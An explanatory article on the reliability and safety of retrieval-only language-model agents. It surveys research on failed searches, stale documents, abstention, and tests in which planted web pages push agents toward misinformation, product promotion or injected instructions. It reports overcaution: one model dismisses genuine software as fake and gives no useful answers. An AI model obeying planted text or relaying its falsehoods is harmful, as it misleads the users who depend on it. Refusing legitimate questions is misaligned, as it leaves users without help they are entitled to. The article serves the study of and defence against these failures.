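# Safety and reliability of lightweight language-model agents whose only tool is a document retriever

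## How an agent with only a retriever works

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps, calling on other software along the way. A language model is a system that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some agents can send email, run code or make payments, but a retrieval-only agent can only send queries to a tool that returns documents and write answers to the user. Security engineers would tend to approve of this restriction because it follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a component only the access its task needs. The agent can still give wrong or harmful answers, and how this happens depends on how it searches for and reads documents.

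People call these agents "lightweight" for two reasons. The model may be small, with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or it may be one of the "mini" models that vendors sell beside their largest ones. Or the scaffold, which is the software around the model that runs the steps, calls the retriever and decides when to stop, may be thin. A thin scaffold can surround a very large model, so one sense does not imply the other. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) built an agent that is lightweight in both senses, using a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters with a search tool and a limit on the number of steps.

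### The loop

Most agents of this type follow a pattern from *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, who tested it on questions about Wikipedia, among other tasks. The model writes a thought, usually a line or two of reasoning, and then an action, which here is a call to the retriever. The scaffold runs the call and appends the result, called the observation, to the text so far. The model then reads the whole text again and writes its next thought.

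All the text the model reads at a given step is its context. Write *s* for the operator's instructions, *q* for the user's question, and τₜ, aₜ and oₜ for the thought, action and observation at step *t*. Then:

c₁ = (s, q)

(τₜ, aₜ) ~ π( · | cₜ), where aₜ is either search(query) or finish(answer)

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, τₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The policy π is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next thought and action given the context so far. A search adds the thought, the action and the resulting observation to the context, while a finish action ends the run. *DLLM-Searcher* (2026) uses almost exactly this notation. Yao and colleagues count a thought as a type of action that changes nothing outside the model and so returns no observation, but the loop is the same.

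In the basic version of this loop, everything stays in the context. A misleading passage retrieved at step 1 is still there at step 5 and may have influenced every search in between. When a run outgrows the context window, some scaffolds have the model replace the earlier steps with a summary, which may or may not keep the misleading part.

The single-tool design is in current use. In *KARL* (2026), the data and AI software company Databricks described an agent for searching company documents. Its only external tool is a search over an index, and at each step its context holds the system prompt (the operator's instructions) and the earlier calls with their results. The underlying model, GLM 4.5 Air, is not small, so KARL is lightweight only in its scaffold. In *Meet KARL*, a post for customers, Databricks wrote that the research "is making its way into" the agents it already sells, but it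 did not say that customers are running KARL itself.

### How a retriever ranks passages

The retriever searches a corpus, the collection of documents open to it, and usually does so in one of two ways. *DAT* (2025), a proposal for combining them, sets the two side by side. Keyword ranking, most often with a formula called BM25, gives a passage a higher score the more of the query's words it contains, with rare words counting for more. Dense retrieval works with embeddings. An embedding model turns the query and each passage into a list of numbers, and training has pushed it to give similar lists to texts that belong together. The score of a passage *d* for a query *x* is then typically the dot product of the two lists,

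score(x, d) = E(x) · E(d),

or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever sorts by score and hands over the top *k* passages. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, describe the same procedure for retrieval-augmented generation, the general practice of fetching text and adding it to a model's input. KARL's retriever returns up to 20 passages per query.

Only the words of the query and the words of the passage go into either score. Who wrote the passage, when, and whether anyone approved it play no part unless the operator adds them separately. *MIRAGE* (2026), a defence against misinformation, does add them: it ranks passages by similarity, and afterwards applies a hand-set table of trust in which an encyclopedia gets 0.90, a government or university site 0.80 and a forum 0.20. (A commercial web search engine may weigh a site's reputation in its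 own ranking, but the agent sees only the resulting order.)

A retriever's score also does not measure whether a passage is true. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested retrieval models on the start of a factual passage and four possible continuations, one correct and three with a single detail changed. The embedding models typically scored the correct continuation highest 25 to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models from which they were made chose correctly 60 to 70% of the time. The two results are not fully comparable, because the researchers determined the language models' choices from the probability of each continuation and the embedding models' choices from cosine similarity. Developers do not train retrievers to spot a changed detail, so a passage with one wrong figure ranks about as well as the passage with the right one.

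Dense retrievers can rank a document without the answer above one that contains it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of documents that differed in one respect at a time, and found that they favour short documents, early mentions, repeated names and exact word matches. When a document with all of these features but no answer was paired with one that contained the answer, the retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in fewer than 10% of cases.

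### Three kinds of retriever

A closed index holds a fixed set of documents that the operator has chosen. Outsiders cannot add to it, though insiders may be able to. The index also has gaps. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked a Wikipedia index that many researchers use to train search agents and found that it lacked some or all of the supporting evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. One agent still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, presumably largely from what the model had memorised, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent found support for it in the index.

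A web search service exposes the agent to text that anyone can publish, and its results change from day to day. Coelho and colleagues trained their agent on a fixed snapshot of the web and then connected it to live search. They had removed the tool for visiting pages, so the model could read only the passages the service returned.

Some tools fetch any web address the model writes. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent with both this kind of tool and a search tool. Fetching matters for security because whoever runs the server at that address can read any text the model put in the address. This makes the tool an outbound channel, through which text from the agent can reach someone other than its user. A tool that opens documents by their number in a closed index looks similar in the agent's log but does not contact an outside server.

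### A travel-policy assistant

An imaginary company has an assistant that answers questions about business travel. Its only tool, search(query), covers a closed index of 2,000 internal documents: the current travel policy, older versions of it, meeting notes, trip reports, and team pages. Many employees can edit these documents. Each search returns five snippets, which are short extracts shown in place of the full documents. An employee asks how much she may spend per night on a hotel in Lisbon and whether she needs approval.

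| Step | Thought | Action | Most useful snippet returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the nightly hotel limit for Lisbon. | search("hotel limit per night Lisbon") | Current travel policy: €160 a night in band B cities, €210 in band A |
| 2 | The limit depends on the band, so I need Lisbon's. | search("travel policy city bands Lisbon") | Annex to the current policy: Lisbon is in band B |
| 3 | The approval rule is still missing. | search("hotel booking approval rule") | Current travel policy: a manager must approve any booking above the limit |
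| 4 | I have both parts of the answer. | finish("Up to €160 a night. You need a manager's approval only above that.") | None |

This run succeeded, but it could have gone wrong in writing the query, ranking the results, cutting the text to a snippet, reading the snippet, deciding when to stop, or writing the answer.

The query in step 1 happens to use the same word as the policy, "hotel". The match would have been weaker if the policy had used "lodging" or the employee had typed "Lisboa". Fayyaz and colleagues found a retriever that failed to match "Esteban Gomez" with "Estevao Gomes".

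Even a well-worded query depends on the ranking. A two-line note about a team trip that mentions "Lisbon" and "hotel" three times each could push the policy out of the top five. *CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much bad ranking lowers performance by moving every retrieved document that contained the right answer to the top of the list. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose by 14.7% for a small agent with 7 billion parameters and by 26.8% for an even smaller one with 3 billion.

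Truncation can hide a passage even when the retriever ranks it correctly. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the agent sees only the first 512 tokens of each search result, a few hundred words, and needs a second tool to open the rest. The travel assistant has no second tool, so it may never see a rule on page nine that suspends the policy's limits during trade fairs. Truncation can also happen earlier, when the operator builds the index. In one of KARL's test collections, the index covers only the first 512 tokens of each document, which contain 86.5% of the evidence needed to answer the questions.

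Suppose now that nobody has attacked the system, but the search returns the 2023 policy, with a limit of €130, because someone forgot to delete the file. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this situation with rules and recommendations that had since changed. It added one outdated document to questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. Even with no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model then got 30% of them wrong and a Qwen model 37%. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so they could generally use what they read but had difficulty telling when to disregard it. When the text explicitly said when the old rule had stopped applying, the larger models switched to the new answer almost every time. Dates alone helped only modestly, so a company can't count on "2023" in a file name to prevent these errors.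 In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models likewise did little better than chance at giving more weight to accurate claims than to inaccurate ones.

The agent can stop too early or too late. After step 1, the assistant could have guessed band B and finished. The guess would have been right, but the employee could not have known it was a guess. Databricks describes a run in which KARL gave up after 13 queries, although it had already fetched the figures it needed and only had to do the arithmetic. Before Databricks trained it for search, GLM 4.5 Air sometimes kept checking until it had used up its 200 steps and never answered.

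Last, the agent can give a wrong answer even after retrieving all the evidence it needs. Databricks looked at 87 questions on which three versions of its model had each retrieved every necessary document. The version without search training answered correctly in 53% of runs, and the most heavily trained one in 71%. It is hard to say how many of the remaining errors came from poor reading and how many from poor reasoning, but better retrieval alone would have fixed few of them.

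### Instructions and documents arrive as the same kind of text

So far, every document has been written in good faith, though some have been out of date. But many people can edit the travel assistant's 2,000 documents, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the operator's words in its context from an editor's.

The scaffold joins the instructions, the question and the retrieved snippets into one sequence of tokens. The model converts every token into numbers with the same function, regardless of where the token came from. As *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) sets out formally, nothing in those numbers marks one part of the text as trusted and another as untrusted. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can pass user input in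 a form that the database engine will never execute as a command. According to the guidance, in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

Operators put markers around retrieved text and warn the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such measures useful but denies that they create a hard security boundary. They are awkward to apply to a document like a travel policy, which consists largely of instructions ("book through the portal", "keep your receipts") that the assistant should report but not carry out. A model will not necessarily obey everything it reads, and training can make it obey retrieved text less often. But the architecture does not guarantee that it won't obey, so how often it does has to be measured by experiment.

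A planted document is one that an attacker has put where the retriever will find it. It may contain a falsehood, such as a hotel limit of €400. If it contains instructions meant to make the model obey the attacker instead of its user, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. Researchers measure both kinds of attack by their attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the unwanted outcome occurs. Each experiment defines its own unwanted outcome, so the same rate in two experiments may describe very different dangers.

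It also matters where the test begins. A planted document has to reach the top *k* before it can influence anything, so that

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(unwanted outcome | retrieved).

If the retriever returns the attacker's document for half of the relevant questions, and the model then does what the attacker intended in 60% of those runs, the attack succeeds on 30% of the relevant questions. An experimenter who puts the document directly into the context measures only the 60%.

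## The Wikipedia agent of 2022: searches that miss the evidence

The agent that Yao and colleagues tested on Wikipedia in 2022 had a cruder retriever than the travel assistant. The agent could take three actions. Search took the name of an article and returned its first five sentences, or five similar titles if no article had that name. Lookup returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, like the find function in a browser. Finish submitted the answer. The researchers deliberately kept the retriever weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for. The model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, so only the agent's scaffold was lightweight.

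The agent was tested on HotpotQA, whose questions each depend on at least two Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little to tell. For comparison, the same model wrote out its reasoning step by step without search. With search it judged 60.9% of the FEVER claims correctly, against 56.3% without. On HotpotQA search made it slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%.

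Those scores are now far out of date. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.3% on HotpotQA for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's small models, though with more lenient scoring. Researchers still find that current agents make most of the kinds of errors behind the 2022 scores.

### What went wrong in the 2022 runs

For each method, Yao and colleagues took 50 runs with a correct answer and 50 with a wrong one, and labelled them by hand. They gave these causes for the wrong answers on HotpotQA:

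| Cause | Agent with search | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | Does not apply |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the answer key | 29% | 28% |

The sample is small, and 23% of it is about a dozen runs, but the difference in the third row is too large to be an accident of sampling. The zero applies only to wrong answers. Among the agent's correct answers, 6% rested on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for the model without search. The researchers also noticed that the model struggled to recover and rephrase its search after a useless result, so poor searches may have caused some of the reasoning errors too.

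One reasoning error occurred only in the agent. The agent would repeat an earlier thought and action, get the same observation back, and repeat them again. The researchers suspected greedy decoding, which generates text by always choosing the most probable next token. No randomness can then break the cycle, and each repetition adds another copy of the pattern to the context the model is continuing.

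A step limit ends such a loop with little loss of accuracy. Yao and colleagues stopped the agent after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, because more steps did not improve the results. Of the runs that reached a correct answer, only 0.84% on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER had used every step.

But the agent still has to output something when it reaches the limit. In these cases, the model answered the question 21 times from memory and the agent returned the most common answer. This raised the HotpotQA score from 27.4% to 35.1%. The vote from memory scored 33.4% on its own, so the searches added only 1.7 points. These fallback answers also give the user no document to check them against, and the user won't know that unless the scaffold adds a warning.

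### Documents that were within reach

A run may miss a needed document because the retriever could not find it or because the agent never sent the query that would have found it. The log looks the same in both cases. Wei and colleagues call the document "unreachable" in the first case and "unasked" in the second, and they found a way to show that some documents were unasked rather than unreachable.

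One of the questions is who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the corpus included a page about him. The agent searched for the newspaper, its publisher and "married" in one query, and got a page about William Cooper Nell, who had written for the paper. It then searched for Nell's wife.

The experiment kept the retriever, the corpus and the model fixed and added a checklist to the scaffold. After a first search, the model lists the sub-questions it has to settle. It uses the open items to guide each new query, and may answer only when it has settled them all or used up its 15 rounds of search. If this version retrieves a document that the plain agent missed, then the plain agent could have retrieved it with a different query. If it also fails, the result is inconclusive, since some other query might have worked.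 On the *North Star* question, the checklist version found Helen Pitts Douglass in two rounds.

Wei and colleagues ran both versions on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions chain together two to four facts and whose makers marked the paragraphs each answer needs. The wrong answers divided as follows:

| Cause | Plain agent | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| A needed passage never arrived | 382 | 234 |
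| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| The agent gave up | 36 | 70 |
| The two scoring methods disagreed | 81 | 91 |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

With a different embedding model, cases of missing evidence fell from 383 to 274, but total wrong answers fell only from 577 to 572, a gain of half a point in accuracy. So the checklist considerably reduced missing evidence but hardly reduced wrong answers. The gain looks larger in the main results, where accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, which would mean 498 wrong answers instead of 533. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch.

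The fall from 382 to 234 probably also overstates the improvement. If the checklist agent closed an item while its passage was still missing, the researchers counted a reasoning error. The plain agent has no checklist, so they counted the same mistake as missing evidence. Some of the 138 reasoning errors are therefore runs in which the agent never retrieved a passage it needed, and the table does not separate them. The *North Star* run still proves that the plain agent can miss a document within its reach, but how often this happens is less certain than the headline numbers suggest.

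### Several searches in a row

Without the checklist, a missing passage accounted for 62% of wrong answers to two-step questions, 73% for three steps and 81% for four. Some increase is what simple probability would lead one to expect. The travel assistant needed three searches to answer the Lisbon question. If each search succeeds with probability *p*, and the searches are independent of one another, then

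P(all three succeed) = p³.

For p = 0.8 this is 0.512, so all three searches succeed in only 51% of runs. For p = 0.9 it is 73%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that half of all questions are easy and every search on them succeeds, while each search on the other half succeeds with probability 0.6. The average success rate is still 0.8, but all three searches now succeed in (1 + 0.6³)/2, or 61%, of runs.

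Retries help more. If the agent notices a failed search and tries again, with another independent 0.8 chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and all three succeed in 88% of runs. But if one needed document in ten is unreachable, retries cannot raise the success rate above 90% for each step or 73% for all three together.

The results on MuSiQue are surprisingly close to the simple formula's predictions. When scored by whether the correct answer appears in its text, the checklist agent got 57.7% of two-step questions right. That implies a success rate of √0.577, or about 0.76, per step, which predicts 44% for three steps and 33% for four. The measured figures were 44.0% and 31.9%. Some of this agreement must be luck, because a second method, in which a language model judges the answers, gave 56.8%, 50.6% and 28.9% for two, three and four steps. A "step" here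 also includes reading the passage and reasoning from it, so 0.76 isn't the success rate of the search alone.

### Whether better retrievers still matter

An agent that can search again might make up for a poor retriever by rewriting its queries. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent whose only tool was search, changing the retriever and nothing else. BM25, a keyword formula, came twelfth of 13 retrievers when each had to rank passages for the original question. But when the agent, running on GPT-5-mini, used BM25 to answer 175 questions, its answers scored 4.42 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 4.43 using the best retriever. The agent needed an average of 5.7 rounds of search with BM25 and 5.1 with the best retriever.

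The quality scores don't separate retrievers well, since a language model awarded them and even the worst retriever in this test got 4.35. But BM25's recovery has a plausible explanation, since the agent's later queries contained concrete keywords, which BM25 matches.

Rewriting a query fails when the results give the model no new information. In one run, the agent worded its query differently in each of 12 rounds, but the 60 passages it received included only 28 distinct ones. The scaffold in Wei and colleagues' experiment sends back a notice when the agent repeats a query, but only if the wording is the same. In another run, 13 rounds failed to retrieve either of the relevant documents about a piece of robotics software, and the agent wrongly concluded that the software's developers had deprecated it. An agent can also keep searching after it has found the evidence. One had the passage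 it needed by round 2 but searched for four more rounds.

*Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) asks whether keyword search is enough for stronger models. Its agent has three read-only tools and answers 830 difficult questions from a closed index of about 100,000 documents. With GPT-5 and BM25, it got 74.6% right, slightly more than the 73.0% of an earlier GPT-5 agent with a dense retriever. The two agents also had different scaffolds, so the retrievers alone may not explain the difference. On a sample of 100 questions, adjusting how BM25 treats long documents and repeated words raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. A strong model may therefore not need a dense retriever, but its retriever does need to be well adjusted. CoSearch found that small agents also benefit from better ranking.

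Hsu and colleagues also tracked where the model missed evidence. Each search stored a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents and showed the model extracts from the top five. The model could then page through the rest of the list or open a document. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the stored lists contained 94.1% of the needed documents. The model saw extracts from 58.2% of the needed documents, opened or cited 40.9%, and answered 54.8% of the questions correctly. Extending the lists from five documents to 1,000 for GPT-5.4 raised the share of needed documents in them from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the model never saw extracts from more than 74.7% of the needed documents.

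Even a very capable model can repeat the mistake about Nell. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 69.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 83.1%. When only GPT-5.5 succeeded, Opus had often picked a weak candidate and kept searching for more about it, while GPT-5.5 dropped the candidate and went back to the clues in the question. Opus also made fewer than half as many tool calls as GPT-5.5.

The time limit explained few of the errors in this system. The scaffold normally blocks the tools after three and a half minutes and prompts the model to answer. On the 100-question sample with GPT-5.4, accuracy was 82% under this rule and 83% when the researchers raised the limit from five minutes to an hour. It was 76% when they replaced the time limit with a limit of 100 steps.

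### Reading more of each page

If the model misses evidence because it sees only an extract, the obvious remedy is to show it the full text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch-then-Explore*, compared agents that differed only in how they could read web pages, using 200 questions that require long searches. One agent saw nothing but the snippets in the search results. Another could save whole pages and search within them later. Saving pages raised accuracy from 27.5% to 44.5% for a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, from 37.5% to 52.5% for a larger Qwen3.5 model, and from 62.0% to 70.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the three. (Each figure is the best of three runs, so all of them are somewhat flattering.)

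Accuracy also depends on how the agent reads a page. The smallest model scored 30.5% when it saw only one excerpt from a page, chosen when the page was opened, which was barely better than with snippets. It scored 37.5% with a summary of the page. Both methods are limited because software chooses what the model will see before the model knows which detail it needs. An agent that keeps the page can search it again with a better query.

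More text can also make the evidence harder for a model to use. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compared short extracts with longer texts that contained the same evidence. All three models tested did substantially better with the extracts in controlled examples, but better with the full text on examples from HotpotQA, perhaps because the extracts there left out something the models needed. It seems safest to let the agent open and search a document when a snippet is not enough, without loading every full document into the context.

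On the open web, this remedy makes the agent less secure, because the page-fetching tool adds an outbound channel and the agent reads more of any unreliable page.

### Small models with the answer in front of them

The remedies above depend on the model using the right passage once it has it. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested whether models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters do this. In the main experiment, four of them received a passage containing the correct answer. The largest of the four, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, gave the correct answer only 14.6% of the time on questions it could not answer from memory.

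Retrieved text also made the models lose answers they already had. The 7-billion model could answer 18.5% of the questions from memory. When it received passages from an ordinary dense retriever, it got only 48.8% of those questions right, a loss of 51.2 points. On the remaining 81.5% of questions it gained 8.0 points. The net effect on accuracy was

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 percentage points.

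Based on these figures, the model would perform better without a retriever. Telling a smaller model that it could ignore unhelpful passages made almost no difference.

There are good reasons to doubt that small models are quite this bad. Pandey required an exact match with the expected answer, and more lenient scoring raises the 14.6% to about 21%. The four models are from an older generation, and Pandey compressed them to run on cheap hardware. The choice of passages is a more serious problem. A passage qualified if it contained the words of the answer, and the corpus was a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia. Pandey found a qualifying passage for 756 of 1,000 questions, but such a small sample is unlikely to answer three quarters of them. Many of these passages probably mention the right name or date in an unrelated context, and a model that ignored those was reading correctly.

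Other results are more encouraging. The models that Ahmed and colleagues tested almost always followed an up-to-date document. Training also makes a large difference, as was already clear in 2022. When Yao and colleagues gave PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters only a few examples to imitate, the search agent did worse than every method that lacked search or written reasoning. After training on 3,000 successful runs, it did better than all of them, and the 8-billion-parameter agent beat every version of the 62-billion-parameter model that had only been given examples. A company that wants a small retrieval-only agent should therefore test the exact model it plans to use, on documents that contain the answers, before it spends money on a better retriever.

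### Permission to say "not found"

A standard retriever returns its top *k* passages even if none is relevant, so the agent has to recognise when the evidence is insufficient and be allowed to report that. In the 2022 experiments, "not enough information" was a valid answer on FEVER, but HotpotQA always expected a specific answer.

Before measuring how often an agent abstains, researchers have to decide what counts. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a strict definition for questions that have no answer. The model must stop searching and state that it cannot answer the question. If it expresses doubt and then answers anyway, or keeps searching, it has not abstained. (Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour, and better retrieval accuracy does not restore it when retrieved text has weakened it.)

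*Beyond Top-K* (2026) shows why a low rate of invented answers can be misleading. It compared seven systems on 51 questions about one document, five of which the document did not answer. A system with dense retrieval answered four of those five anyway. An agent that could search repeatedly answered none of them, but it also abstained on eight of the 46 answerable questions. A simple text-matching system answered none of the five and never abstained on the others, so avoiding invented answers does not have to mean abstaining on answerable questions. With only five unanswerable questions, the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

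An operator can write instructions that allow the agent to abstain. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) uses a Wikipedia agent with the same three actions as the original. One version of the instructions tells it to abstain when it cannot give a valid answer, to ask for missing details, and to point out false assumptions in the question. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) compares permission in the instructions with a signal from the retriever. It removes the Wikipedia articles that answer each question, so an agent can be right only from memory. In some runs the search tool then reports that it found no reliable results, and in others the instructions tell the agent to answer "unknown" if it lacks evidence.

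Whichever method the operator chooses, ordinary accuracy scores will not reward it. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the agent gave up almost twice as often with the checklist (70 times, up from 36). Each of these counted as a wrong answer, the same as a confident falsehood, though the falsehood is worse for an employee about to book a hotel. A developer who selects models by accuracy alone will tend to favour those that guess, because a guess is sometimes right. When a run exhausts its searches, a better option is for the checklist scaffold to give a partial answer and list the items it could not support. The travel assistant could then tell the employee that the limit in Lisbon is €160 a night and that it did not find the rule on approval.

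## One unreliable page among the search results

An agent can find the right document and still give a wrong answer because an unreliable page arrived with it. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such pages are on the open web. The researchers had a language model write one plausible query for each of 1,000 imaginary people, and collected up to ten Google results per query. The same model classified 380 of the 8,933 results (4.3%) as probable content farms, which are sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. If such pages turn up independently, a search that returns five results has about a 20% chance (1 − 0.957⁵) of including at least one. This is a rough estimate of exposure to poor sources, not to falsehoods, because it relies on a model's classifications and content farms aren't always wrong.

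Dong and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google search. The answer flipped in 46 cases. The researchers read these cases and found that search had mostly made the model more willing to accept risky or unproven treatments, often because of anecdotal blogs. The comparison recorded only whether the answer changed, not whether it was right, so some of the 46 changes may be corrections or due to chance.

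A bad answer can do damage even if the agent only reads and writes text. One developer used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500.

### How the 300 tests work

In the main experiment, Dong and colleagues gave agents harmless questions and added one generated page to the real search results. They used 300 questions, 60 for each of five unwanted outcomes: promoting a particular product whatever its quality, repeating a stereotype, giving dangerous advice, stating a falsehood, and obeying an instruction in the page. Obeying here means only putting certain information into the answer. Typical questions ask for the best antivirus program, a homemade pesticide recipe, or evidence that a new migraine drug damages the liver.

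Language models did most of the test writing. One model devised a situation in which an ordinary user might encounter the risk, chose the unwanted outcome, and wrote the question, guidelines for the page and a checklist for judging the answer. Another model wrote the page from the guidelines and gave it the date of the test. The researchers wanted each scenario to take place after the tested models' training data ended, so that the models could not answer from memory alone.

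Drafts were then kept only if Qwen3-8B produced the unwanted outcome with the added page and avoided it without the page. Only 300 of 2,590 drafts passed. This filter removes tests that no agent could fail, but it also means that every remaining page had already fooled a small model. The attack success rates are therefore a poor guide to how likely a randomly chosen bad page is to mislead an agent. A side experiment with product questions indicates how much the selection matters. GPT-5-mini failed 6% of the tests that had fooled only Qwen3-8B, but 31% of those that had also fooled GPT-5-mini itself at its lowest reasoning setting.

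GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers against the checklists. On a sample of 200 answers, its judgments matched one human reviewer's 96% of the time and the other's 98%. When the search results did not include the added page, it flagged an average of 0.81% of answers, so nearly all the failures were due to the page.

### Three scaffolds, and the effect of more searches

Dong and colleagues tested 17 models in up to three scaffolds. In the fixed-search scaffold, the software sends the user's question to Google word for word, and the model answers from the five results. In the tool-calling scaffold, the model writes its own queries and may search up to three times, which makes it a retrieval-only agent. With GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3-8B as the model, this agent is lightweight in both senses. The deep-research scaffold breaks the question into parts, searches for each, reviews what it has found and may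 repeat the process. The added page appeared only in the first search's results, always in last place.

These are the attack success rates for GPT-4.1-mini:

| Scaffold | All five outcomes | Misinformation | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed search | 90.5% | 96.7% | 88.9% |
| Tool calling | 77.8% | 90.6% | 79.4% |
| Deep research | 57.4% | 77.2% | 9.4% |

In the tool-calling scaffold, the 17 models averaged 49.3%. The safest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 4.6%, closely followed by GPT-5-mini at 4.9% and GPT-5 at 5.0%, so small models are not necessarily less safe than large ones. Training seems to matter more than size here, since the Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters scored 70.8%, 65.8% and 68.4%, while a revised version of the largest scored 36.1%.

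For most models, pages containing misinformation were the most dangerous. GPT-5 with tool calling never obeyed an injected instruction but still failed some of the other tests. Developers train models specifically to resist injected instructions, and an order to the reader also looks out of place in a reference page, while a false claim does not. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found the same contrast when they hid text in a web page where only software would read it. The text misled Gemini 3 Flash in 2.3% of cases when worded as an instruction and in 18.2% when worded as a statement of fact.

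Deep research looks safer than tool calling in the table, but it also searches more. To separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the extra searches, Dong and colleagues reran GPT-4.1-mini with both scaffolds on the same budget of three, six or nine searches. When the tool-calling agent was free to stop early, it failed about 74% of the tests whatever the budget. When it had to use the whole budget, its failure rate fell to 49.9%, 43.7% and 36.7%. Deep research failed more often under the same requirement, at 59.4%, 56.4% and 46.2%. The extra searches therefore probably explain most of deep research's advantage, and a developer could get the same benefit by not letting a small agent stop after its first search.

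The benefit may be smaller in practice. Because the bad page appeared only in the first search, each further search added only ordinary results, which diluted it. When the researchers moved the page to the last of three searches, the attack succeeded more often. On the real web, a popular falsehood might also appear in the results of every search.

GPT-5-mini failed 16.1% of the tests with deep research, compared with 4.9% with tool calling. This is probably because the deep research scaffold runs each part of the question through a fixed search step, and GPT-5-mini failed 18.9% of the tests with fixed search.

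Users would have trouble noticing any of this. A model rated how helpful the answers seemed, and the tool-calling agents averaged 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page and 91.4 without it.

### Deployment, and newer models

These tests insert the bad page directly into the results, so they do not measure how likely a search is to return it. That likelihood depends on the search engine, the question and the efforts of whoever wrote the page. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their rates as estimates of failure in deployed systems. They also could not test commercial search products, because they had to intercept the search tool to add the page.

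Some of the study's design choices understate the danger. The page generator had no instruction to be persuasive, and adding one raised the success rate. Putting the page first instead of last raised the rate from 90.5% to 94.6% for GPT-4.1-mini with fixed search. However, selecting tests that had already fooled Qwen3-8B tends to overstate the danger. Small differences also mean little, since GPT-4.1-mini with tool calling scored 77.8% in the main results, 74.6% in the budget comparison and 66.6% in a comparison of search engines.

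Putting misleading pages on the actual web would be more realistic, but real people would find them. For this reason, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) also inserts its misleading documents by simulation.

The 17 models all date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, most from 2026, on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. In one condition, they replaced the first of ten search results with a page that seemed to come from an institution and recommended a particular product or service. On average, the agents relayed the recommendation in 14.2% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini never did, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 27.3%.

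The two experiments count different outcomes, so their results don't show that the danger fell from 49.3% to 14.2% in a year. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both, and it did somewhat worse in the newer one (18.2%, compared with 11.0% with tool calling in the older one). That makes it less likely that the newer test is simply easier, and suggests that some of the improvement is real. But 18.2% of 44 questions is only eight answers, so this is limited evidence. The rates also rose well above 14.2% when several pages supported the same false claim, which an attacker can arrange by planting several pages.

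Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, also rejected genuine software. Chen and colleagues asked it ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program, without altering the search results. It gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it dismissed the program or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten questions properly, but when the researchers added three pages about an invented add-on, it recommended installing the add-on every time. An agent that rejects everything unfamiliar will score well on tests of gullibility, so such tests also need matching questions with good sources.

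### When memory and retrieved text disagree

A language model has usually memorised something about the subject of a question, and the retrieved text may contradict it. In a retrieval-only agent, the model has to decide which to follow, and no simple rule gets this right. Operators add a retriever because a model's memory is incomplete and out of date, so the agent should follow a newer document unless that document is false.

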